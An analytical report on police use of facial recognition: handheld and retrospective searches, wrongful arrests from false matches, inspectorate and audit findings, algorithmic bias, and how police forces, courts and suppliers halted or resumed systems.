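With operator-initiated facial recognition, one officer may make all the decisions that several people share in a live deployment. She has more time to decide because the person is standing in front of her rather than walking away. But she has stopped the person before running the search, and she may take the result as confirming a suspicion she already had.

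The Met's trial limits when an officer may run a phone search. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that 100 specially trained officers are taking part for six months. An officer may search someone's face in only two situations: when she believes the person has committed a recordable offence, cannot establish who they are and suspects them of refusing or falsifying their details, or after an arrest or detention in which the law already allows her to take a photograph. Before searching, she must exhaust other reasonable ways of identifying the person. She must also review any match alongside the other information she has.

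Under these rules, the officer can stop the identification by deciding not to search, rejecting the match or letting the person go. The rules do not require anyone else to agree with her. The officer who suspected the person of lying also judges whether the faces match. This is close to the situation in which Stewart and Kukucka's participants favoured the candidate with a criminal record.

Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents began using in 2025, has much weaker limits. It compares a photograph with about 200 million government images and returns a name and information about immigration status. The news site 404 Media, citing an internal government document, reported that people could not refuse a scan. Later that year, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee said ICE had told the committee that the agency treats a match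 as a "definitive" determination of status and that an agent may disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship.

If that account is right, the policy removes the most useful check in a mobile search. An agent can examine a birth certificate on the spot, and it may be the only available evidence that did not come from the match itself. The certificate can be forged or belong to someone else, so the agent may have good reason to verify it. Ignoring it is much harder to justify, because the agent would then have no way to discover that the app was wrong.

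The size of the app's database makes such errors more likely. The Home Office's worst-case rate for live systems is about one false match in 60 million comparisons. At that rate, searching 200 million images for someone who is not in the database would return about three false matches. Mobile Fortify uses different software, posed photographs and perhaps a stricter threshold, so its false match rate may be far lower. Even so, a threshold that suits a watchlist of 10,000 would be unsafe for a database this large.

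In January 2026, 404 Media reported on a woman whom immigration agents had detained in Oregon. An agent scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, neither of them hers. When two names conflict, at least one must be wrong, so this is as clear a sign of error as an agent is likely to see. After only one scan, the agent would have had a single plausible name and no such warning.

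Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* that ICE plans to share the technology, and that more than a thousand agencies could get a facial recognition app that checks immigration status. Some local police already had access to one by June, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. Immigration law will be a small part of the job for many of these officers, so they will be less likely to recognise a wrong result or know which documents would disprove it.

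A second reviewer would be easier to provide for a phone search than for a van, because the officer has stopped the person and the phone already has a connection. The app could withhold the name until a trained reviewer elsewhere had compared the two faces without knowing why the officer made the stop. This might add a minute or two, less time than Thompson spent trying to prove who he was. If the reviewer decided the faces didn't match, the officer would still have to accept that and let the person leave, unless she had another lawful reason to hold them.

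## What stops a wrong match from becoming an arrest in after-the-fact searches?

In a retrospective search, the software finishes in seconds, but weeks can pass before an officer acts on the result. By then there is no running process to switch off, and a mistaken identification continues only because people pass it on. To stop it, someone has to doubt a colleague's conclusion. The misidentified person, who knows for certain that the match is wrong, usually learns of it when police arrest them.

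### From a picture to a prosecution

A detective sends the probe image, the picture of the unknown person, to a trained operator, who can decline to search it if the quality is too poor. The operator then chooses a possible match from the candidate list or reports that there is none.

Most searches seem to end without a match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches in 2023–24, about 2%. In the other cases, the right person may not have been in the database, or the picture may have been too blurred. The figure does not show how many of the 81 matches were correct.

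If the operator chooses someone, the investigating officer should look for corroboration, such as phone, bank or work records that place the person near the crime. This is the best time to stop a mistaken identification, because the officer has time and the suspect is still free. In the American cases below, police then applied for charges or a warrant, and a judge or court commissioner decided whether they had probable cause. After the arrest, jail staff, prosecutors and defence lawyers can still question the identification, but they depend on what the investigating officer wrote down.

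### What police gain from a search

Police value these searches mainly for their speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about fourteen days without the software and typically minutes with it. In one case, the force searched security camera images and arrested a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. He received a life sentence. A later Home Office factsheet describes a man who, after a search identified him, admitted burgling 79 properties.

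In cases like these, the software supplied a name and the police then built a case. A force that gets a name in ten minutes instead of two weeks could use some of the time saved to corroborate it. Searches can also spare people unwanted publicity, because police have less need to circulate a suspect's picture in the media.

The overall benefit of the searches is harder to judge. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* credits them with 127 arrests after the disorder of summer 2024, but that figure includes any mistaken arrests. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) lists one force's use of the searches against theft and similar crimes as "untested".

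### The inspectorate's findings

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to review retrospective searches. In March and April 2026 inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces: the Met, British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. They also analysed national data, and their report came out in November 2026.

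In its summary of the report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS called the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when used appropriately. But safeguards varied widely. Some forces had established policies, while others relied on limited national guidance. Experienced investigators generally knew that they had to corroborate a match. Less experienced ones often understood this less well, and some did not know that a result was intelligence rather than evidence, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

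Inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reported that less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches. Their inexperience may make them less prepared to question a match.

Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead on the national database, replied that the searches provide "investigative leads, not evidence" and that officers must make further checks before acting. That principle is right, but it may protect suspects less than it seems to, because an officer in England and Wales can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion, which doesn't require evidence fit for a trial. An officer who has learned that a match is only intelligence may still not know what else to find before making an arrest.

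The inspectorate also found that some custody photographs remained searchable after police should have deleted them, so an innocent person could appear on a candidate list just because a force had kept their picture too long. Deleting pictures on time would remove that risk without relying on a reviewer to notice a mistake. Inspectors could not establish with certainty whether a known bias in the database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

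Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC reported figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, and the five categories add up to the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales:

| Result of the audit | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
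| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The figure of two forces understates compliance, because ten others did more than the rules required. The remaining 31 forces, nearly three-quarters, did not show they had met the requirement.

Even a full audit may cover too few searches in a small force. Police make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but several forces make fewer than a thousand each, so their auditors need to examine fewer than ten files. If officers relied too heavily on a match in one search out of every hundred, a random sample of ten files would include such a case only about one time in ten. A sample of 250, the minimum for a force with 25,000 requests, would include one about nine times in ten. A small force would do better to audit every search that led to an arrest.

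### What database users know about a match

The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database alongside the inspection. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

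Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the results may not represent the rest. But about 260 of the 779 respondents, or a third, did not know the rule, which would be a problem even if every user who did not respond knew it. Existing guidance and training are aimed mostly at the people who operate the database, so the investigators who receive their results may know less. The survey measures knowledge, not how often officers skip corroboration, and an officer who misunderstands the legal status of a match can still investigate it properly.

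The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. It wants every force to have a policy on retrospective searches by 30 June 2027. By the same date, it wants the College of Policing to review training for database users and add guidance to the national training for investigators. It also wants officials to review the audit requirements and carry out more data protection assessments, and police chiefs to set rules for communicating with the public. Finally, it wants the Home Office to consider legislation and require a statutory code of practice.

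The deadline for the rest is the end of 2027. By then, police chiefs should decide what data forces must collect on the use and outcomes of searches, the government should set up independent oversight of all police facial recognition, and the Home Office should have a new national search system running, with mandatory training. Forces may therefore start to train investigators better before they have the data to tell whether this works. At present, forces often cannot show that the searches improve their performance, although Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the same inspectorate had encouraged them to search more.

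Big Brother Watch fears that more innocent people will face arrest for crimes in towns they have never visited. It cites two earlier British cases, in which police held one man for nine hours and a roofer ended up in court. The group usually opposes facial recognition, but it accepts that retrospective searches may have a place if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints.

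### How Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail

In December 2019, a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a bank in Potomac, Maryland. The bank's investigator posted security camera pictures on CrimeDex, an online network where police and corporate investigators exchange tips. Someone ran a picture through facial recognition software and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*, a Washington Post reconstruction from court and police records, found it was still unclear who sent the tip. Without knowing who sent it, nobody can check which software produced the match or how many other candidates it returned.

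The identification sounded more certain each time someone passed it on. On 3 March 2020, the bank's investigator wrote in a memo to police in Montgomery County that a reply on CrimeDex had "suggested, using facial recognition software" that Williams was the suspect. The investigator added that a comparison of arrest photographs with the bank's pictures had identified her. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), which represents Williams, quotes the memo in a letter of complaint. About a week later, the investigator told police in Prince George's and Anne Arundel counties that the woman "was recognized" as Williams, but did not mention the software.

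Detectives in all three counties could have ended the case before charging Williams. Each department compared the pictures and charged her in 2020, but no officer reported checking where she had been at the time or whether she had any connection to the state. She was in Oklahoma with her family, celebrating Christmas and her daughter's birthday, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Her phone or bank records might have shown this.

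The detectives' visual check was weak evidence, but the ACLU goes slightly too far in calling it "worthless". Straight Arrow News' *Facial-recognition software sent her to jail for months* reports the ACLU's argument that the check only confirmed that the software had found someone who looked like the suspect. In the hardest band of the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones, so a "yes" was about three times as likely when the match was right. If one in ten names from a search were right, a "yes" would raise the chance that a given name was right to about one in four, which is still far too low to justify jailing anyone.

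Police in Montgomery and Anne Arundel also cited Williams's old convictions for cheque fraud. These made her a more plausible suspect but were weak corroboration. The memo mentions arrest photographs, and searching those tends to return people with a police record. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment also suggests that a record for similar crimes can make an innocent face look guiltier.

Anne Arundel police defend their procedure by saying that they corroborate outside tips and that an independent court commissioner reviews every charge for probable cause. But the commissioner can assess only what the police disclose. The Montgomery detective knew about the facial recognition search but did not mention it when he applied for charges. Police in the other two counties may not have known about it, because the bank's investigator had not told them. They could, however, have asked him how he had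 recognised a woman from Oklahoma.

Fifteen months after the memo, in June 2021, Williams and her daughter were delivering food to an army base in Oklahoma when guards checked their identity cards and found the warrants. The officers who arrested her had little reason to question the warrants. She spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail before police took her to Maryland. There she offered to take a polygraph test and said relatives could give her an alibi, but an officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you."

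Montgomery County eventually dropped its charges, but Williams spent another two months in jail in Prince George's County because she still faced charges elsewhere. The mistaken tip had reached that county's police in about a week, but no one with the power to release her acted on the correction nearly as quickly.

Williams did not learn for years that facial recognition had led police to her, so she could not challenge it while in jail. The ACLU accuses Montgomery police of malicious prosecution, a claim no court has ruled on, and says the three-year limit for a lawsuit has passed. In April 2026, the ACLU asked all three departments for an apology and new policies.

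### Jacksonville and Fargo

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. The 85% is a similarity score, but a detective could easily take it to mean Richardson was probably the seller. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He said he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

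The sheriff's office denied that facial recognition was the deciding factor. Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that officers showed to the witness and his brother. Richardson says nobody contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida. A call to his employer might have ended the case before he spent a day in jail.

The same sheriff's office had run a facial recognition search in an earlier case, after a man tried to lure a child at a restaurant in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach. The software returned Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, and Jacksonville Beach police arrested him in August 2024. Sheriff T.K. Waters later said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause. His officers appear to have needed a written rule that a hit is not probable cause, and a supervisor to enforce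 it.

In a third Jacksonville case, a correct match led to the arrest of the wrong man. Someone on a dating app, who believed he was arranging to meet a 13-year-old girl, sent an undercover officer two photographs he had copied from another man's Facebook page. A search identified the man in the photographs, and the sheriff's office arrested him on that basis alone, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, put the man's losses at $45,000 and found that a police report on the case still existed after a judge ordered it expunged.

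Even a perfect reviewer would have confirmed that match. The police needed to know who had sent the photographs, and they could not learn that from a face. Records from the app, or from the phone used for the account, might have identified the sender.

Bank records helped to prove Angela Lipps's innocence, but only after she had spent nearly six months in jail, Lacsina reported in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. The same article reported that the police had admitted making mistakes in the investigation. US Marshals had arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 because police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of bank fraud there, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Her lawsuit alleges that the police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it, McConvey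 (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Fargo police have said that they took other investigative steps, independent of AI, before seeking charges.

### How a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

If the police build a photo line-up around a facial recognition match, the witness's choice may not corroborate the match, even though a human made it. The witness may pick the suspect only because of the same resemblance that produced the match.

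The software searches perhaps millions of faces for the one most like the offender's. If it returns an innocent person, he will "by algorithmic design, resemble the actual perpetrator", as the ACLU argues in Dillon's lawsuit. The police then fill out the line-up with "fillers", photographs of people they know to be innocent. According to the ACLU, they choose fillers who look like the suspect, not the offender. The suspect may therefore look most like the person the witness remembers, even if everyone in the line-up looks alike.

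How much a witness's choice should count depends on how often witnesses pick innocent suspects:

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect / chance of picking an innocent one)

Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time, and the chance of guilt before the line-up is one in four. The other figures in the table are also invented for illustration.

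| How police found the suspect | Chance that a witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance of guilt after the witness picks him |
|---|---|---|
| Through evidence unrelated to his looks | 5% | 77% |
| Through a search for similar faces | 40% | 29% |

The witness might be equally confident in both cases, and a detective could accurately write "the witness identified the suspect" in either. But in the second case the line-up has added almost no new evidence. A second witness would not help much, because the same resemblance could mislead both.

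A line-up can still help after a search. A witness may remember a scar or the shape of a nose that the camera did not capture, and may reject the suspect because of it. But police should first look for evidence that does not depend on appearance. If they find it, they may not need the line-up, and if it points to someone else, they can avoid showing a witness an innocent look-alike.

### Detroit's limits on arrests

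A 2024 settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that follows from one. It ended a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had arrested in front of his family after a false match. His case is unrelated to Kimberlee Williams's. Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* described the settlement's policy as the strongest in the United States.

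Maryland's law of the same year is weaker because it only rules out a match as the sole basis for probable cause. A detective could add a line-up or his own comparison of the photographs and argue that the match was no longer the sole basis. The ACLU of Maryland warned the state police in August 2024 that line-ups built from a match were not enough. David Rocah, one of its lawyers, blames the state for refusing to specify what further investigation a match requires, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026).

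Detroit's restrictions might not have prevented Kimberlee Williams's arrest, because the detectives relied on their own comparison and her record instead of a line-up. In ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, her lawyers propose a broader ban on arrests based only on a match followed by any human identification. The broader ban seems justified, because a detective comparing two photographs can make the same mistake as a witness.

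They also want police to stop relying on searches by outside bodies. Police could lose some useful tips as a result. A less restrictive rule would let detectives use such a tip as a reason to investigate, as long as they repeated the search on a police system and told the court where the name came from.

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether the Detroit settlement has reduced wrongful arrests. A few years without a newly reported case in the city would be weak evidence, because such cases rarely come to light anywhere. Researchers could learn more by comparing arrests that followed a search before the settlement with those after it, checking how many had independent corroboration and how many ended in dismissal.

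### How many wrongful arrests are there?

Reason reported in June 2026 that the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after relying on facial recognition. The ACLU's count in April was 14. The organisation represents some of these people and campaigns for limits on the technology. Payne's report on the man with the copied photographs came out in September, after both counts.

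The list of fifteen cases in about seven years may be incomplete. Lauren Yu, a legal fellow at the ACLU, says there is "no telling how many more" people have had the same experience. Police often do not tell defendants or their lawyers about a search, and someone who accepts a plea bargain may never find out. Cases are more likely to become known if the person has a strong alibi, spends a long time in jail or has a lawyer willing to investigate.

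A rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of arrests that followed a search, and no national figure exists for that. The count is therefore a minimum number of wrongful arrests and cannot show how likely a search is to cause one.

The count also cannot show how often police skip corroboration. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cited a Washington Post investigation as proof that officers "routinely" ignore their own rules and arrest the most likely match. The Post's later summary of that investigation more cautiously referred to "some police departments". If police had told Kimberlee Williams about the search in 2021, her case could have been counted years earlier.

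## Who has halted a deployment or a whole system, and how long did it take?

Bias in a facial recognition system shows up only in tests or combined results, unlike the wrongful arrests in the United States, which came to light one at a time. Only a body with power over the whole system can act on it. British police chiefs had that power in 2024, when they learned from tests that searches of the Police National Database were biased. They tightened the search for a few weeks and then loosened it again.

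### The Police National Database

In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the database's search algorithm, made by Cognitec. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

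Some of the laboratory's searches were for people who were not in its test database, so any face the software returned for them was a false match. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of such searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests describes the bias more mildly, as affecting some groups in limited circumstances at the setting police use. At that setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database.

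Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month, Wilding and Boffey reported. Biometric Update, reporting on the 2026 inspection, wrote instead that the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month. On either account, the stricter setting lasted about two months at most.

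### Fewer false matches or more leads?

A higher threshold removes both right and wrong candidates. At about 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number that returned a face from about 14,000 to 3,500, leaving detectives with about 10,500 fewer leads. A lead helps only if it names the right person, and the council's figures for lost leads do not separate right names from wrong ones.

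At the old threshold, 56 of every 100 searches returned candidates. If the Scottish match rate of about 2% was typical, operators reported a match in only about two of them. The stricter threshold left 42 of those 56 searches with no candidates. Police lost almost nothing of value if neither match was among the 42, but the search became useless if both were. The council could rerun a sample of solved cases at both thresholds to find out how many matches the stricter one loses.

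Pete Fussey, who observed the Met's early trials, asked whether facial recognition only becomes useful if its users accept racial and gender bias. That may overstate the trade-off, because police could use the stricter threshold by default and let a supervisor authorise the lower one for a murder or rape investigation. Police would then accept a higher risk of false matches only in cases where missing a lead matters most.

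The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match. Their review reduces the number of false matches that lead to action, but not necessarily the inequality between groups. If reviewers catch four in five false matches for every group, then among women who are not in the database, a Black woman is still far more likely than a white woman to become a suspect. The Court of Appeal had also held in *Bridges* that a human check does not by itself satisfy the equality duty.

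The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members hold forces to account locally, complained that nobody had told the affected communities (APCC, 2025). It said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that record relied on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. In early 2026, journalists revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that retrospective software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

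The replacement is a new algorithm from Idemia, which the Home Office says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office planned to test it in early 2026, but in November the inspectorate was still asking for the new national system by December 2027. Meanwhile, officials are relying on more training, oversight reporting and equality assessments, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

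The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the database now uses. Big Brother Watch says police still use biased settings. At their usual rate, police would have made roughly 650,000 searches since their chiefs learned of the problem.

### Essex pauses and resumes

Essex Police had weaker evidence of bias in its live system but stopped using the system for more than seven months. The force began live deployments in August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight. In May 2025, experts criticised the force's equality assessment for relying on tests of other companies' algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Even the assessment's threshold of 0.6 came from tests of the software the Met uses, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial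 recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

University of Cambridge researchers tested the system that year by having 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. The cameras identified about half of the actors on the watchlist, and were significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. They wrongly identified only six people, four of them Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, at least four of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time.

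The main finding was that Black people on the watchlist were more likely to be correctly identified than white people on it. Operators could not have corrected this by comparing faces more carefully, because they never see the listed people whom the cameras miss.

Essex Police paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge report, according to its *Live Facial Recognition: Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026). Its last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, about three months after the public criticism. By then the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people, according to Big Brother Watch. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO disclosed it after an audit.

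The National Physical Laboratory's report reached the force three months after the Cambridge one and was more reassuring. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the system detected 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. It detected 89% of listed people overall, compared with about half in the Cambridge test at the same threshold. The laboratory used recorded footage, while the Cambridge test had actors walk past working police cameras, so differences in lighting, angle or distance may explain part of the gap.

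The force kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who thought a higher setting would miss too many offenders. Lowering it to 51 would have increased identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%. If these are percentage points, a crowd of 10,000 with ten listed people would produce 23 more false alerts and, on average, 0.17 more correct ones.

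Essex resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight later announced that the cameras had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and produced 173 alerts, 143 interventions, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The lowest false-alert rate the laboratory reported was one in 57,000 faces, with a watchlist of 1,800. At that rate, 353,000 scans would normally produce about six false alerts. The system may have improved, or the force may have used a shorter watchlist. The reported count of zero would also be too low if operators rejected as wrong any of the 30 alerts that did not lead to an intervention.

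Essex Police also says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' view that chance alone was unlikely to explain why four of the six people misidentified were Black. Six errors are too few to settle the question, so the force would do well to repeat the test with more people.

### New Orleans and Milwaukee

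In New Orleans, a private non-profit called Project NOLA ran a live facial recognition network of more than 200 cameras. From early 2023, the network sent the names and locations of possible matches to police officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance had banned facial recognition as a general surveillance tool and required police to send individual pictures to a state centre, where two examiners had to agree on a match. Officers found this process slow. They made 19 requests in 2023, and only one produced a useful match, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

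On 8 April 2025, the New Orleans police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn off its facial recognition alerts until she was sure they were lawful. A reporter had requested records in February, and a police captain had then identified the alerts as a possible problem during a review. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) made the system public in May. Officers had used it for about two years, and most of the police reports that the newspaper examined did not mention it.

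The order stopped the automated alerts to police but left the cameras scanning. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. The city's chief prosecutor compared such a tip to one from a neighbour looking out of her window. The comparison is imperfect because The Washington Post found that police had often asked Project NOLA to identify or locate people, as well as receiving tips.

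*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that in November 2025, seven months after the order, officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA so that it could look for suspects. The report relies on emails that a privacy researcher obtained. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, presumes the practice continued into 2026, but the researcher had received no later records. The police department dismissed a complaint about the emails, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition.

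Project NOLA could stop the police from using its system more easily than the city could. In September 2025 it cut off officers' remote access to its cameras because the department had given footage of a homicide to a television company. It restored access after a meeting with Kirkpatrick in November but kept the face alerts off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the city council had postponed its decision on new rules. The proposed ordinance had not advanced by December, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

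*Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police department announced a moratorium on all facial recognition on 6 February 2026, the day after a public hearing. At the hearing, the department told the city's Fire and Police Commission that it was still asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for it. The acting chair said she had not known, residents testified for more than three hours, and commissioners discussed ordering the police chief to stop. The department had used the technology since at least 2022 and had disclosed this in April 2025, so the moratorium came more than three years after use began and about ten months after the disclosure.

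### Courts in Britain and Argentina

The Court of Appeal's ruling in *Bridges* in August 2020 also led to a halt. British police forces paused live deployments for nearly two years afterwards, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The court had granted only a declaration, but its ruling gave other forces reason to fear a similar challenge.

In Buenos Aires, a judge suspended the system. The city had launched it in April 2019 to find fugitives, using cameras in the streets and the underground railway. That year, police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery committed by another man with the same name. The system had identified Ibarrola correctly, but someone had entered his identity number in the fugitive database by mistake.

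A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, took the city to court. Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022, after finding that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people although the fugitive list held only tens of thousands. The city denied misusing the data. It had already turned off the matching in March 2020, when the pandemic began, so the order only kept the city from restarting it.

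A second judge declared the system's use unconstitutional in September 2022. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2023 and barred the city from restarting the system until it had set up the oversight bodies required by city law and checked the software for discriminatory effects. The voluntary pause in New Orleans had no such conditions.

### Rite Aid and the suppliers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took longer still to act against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to flag people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with large Black or Asian populations, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers. One of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. In one five-day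 period, the system sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 shops for supposed matches to the same person.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had let staff add poor-quality photographs to the watchlist. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops. It turned off the cameras in July 2020, around the time Reuters published an investigation.

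The FTC announced its order in December 2023, more than three years after Rite Aid turned the cameras off. The order banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for security and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid would also have to stop using any later biometric system that flagged customers if it could not control the risks. The company closed its last shops in 2025, so the ban will probably matter more as a warning to other retailers.

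IBM, Microsoft and Amazon limited their own sales of facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that IBM's and Microsoft's software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and a 2019 study found a similar problem with Amazon's. These studies tested how software classifies a face rather than whether it can match two faces, but they gave the companies good reason to test for bias in matching too.

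IBM said it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, Rekognition, and extended it indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a federal law based on human rights, and no such law exists.

These promises were narrower than they may have sounded. In 2023, IBM signed a contract worth about $70 million with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that includes facial matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its position. A US government inventory published in January 2024 listed an FBI project that used Rekognition. Although a supplier can cut off its own customers quickly, police could still buy the technology from specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which had not joined the withdrawal.

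### What the halts have in common

| System | Problem known or raised | Who halted it, and when | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Police National Database | September 2024, laboratory tests | Police chiefs raised the threshold in autumn 2024, but searches continued | Lowered again within about two months |
| Essex, live | May 2025, public criticism | Police force, after 26 August 2025 | Resumed in April 2026 |
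| New Orleans, live alerts | February 2025, request for records | Police superintendent, 8 April 2025 | Alerts off in December 2025, but officers still sent photographs in November |
| Milwaukee, borrowed searches | April 2025, police disclosure | Police department, 6 February 2026 | Moratorium with no announced end |
| British forces, live | 2018, legal challenge | Forces, after a ruling in August 2020 | Resumed after nearly two years |
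| Buenos Aires, live | 2019, wrongful detention | City, March 2020; judge, April 2022 | Restart barred in 2023 until the city met conditions |
| Rite Aid shops, live | False matches during 2012–20 | Company, July 2020; FTC ban, December 2023 | Last shops closed in 2025 |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | 2018–19, academic tests | Suppliers, June 2020 | Partial limits, with some later government work |

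Nearly all of these halts came after people outside the organisation using the system had tested it, reported on it, challenged it in court or objected in public. The New Orleans halt is a partial exception, because the captain spotted the problem internally, though a reporter was already asking for records. None of the halts is known to have begun with an operator noticing too many false matches.

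Most of the delays lasted months or years, even when the evidence was clear. One likely reason is that the organisation deciding whether to stop would also lose something by stopping. Essex gave up occasional deployments, while a lasting change to the national database would have affected every force's investigations. Police chiefs felt the loss of leads immediately, but the people at greater risk of a false match did not know about the threshold and could not object. An outside authority could weigh the lost leads and the risk of false matches differently, and under Article 5 its refusal obliges EU police to stop.

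A ban on a force's own system does little if officers can use someone else's. The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin got around local bans by asking police in neighbouring towns to run searches. A halt needs to cover requests to outside agencies and private groups, as Milwaukee's moratorium appears to do.

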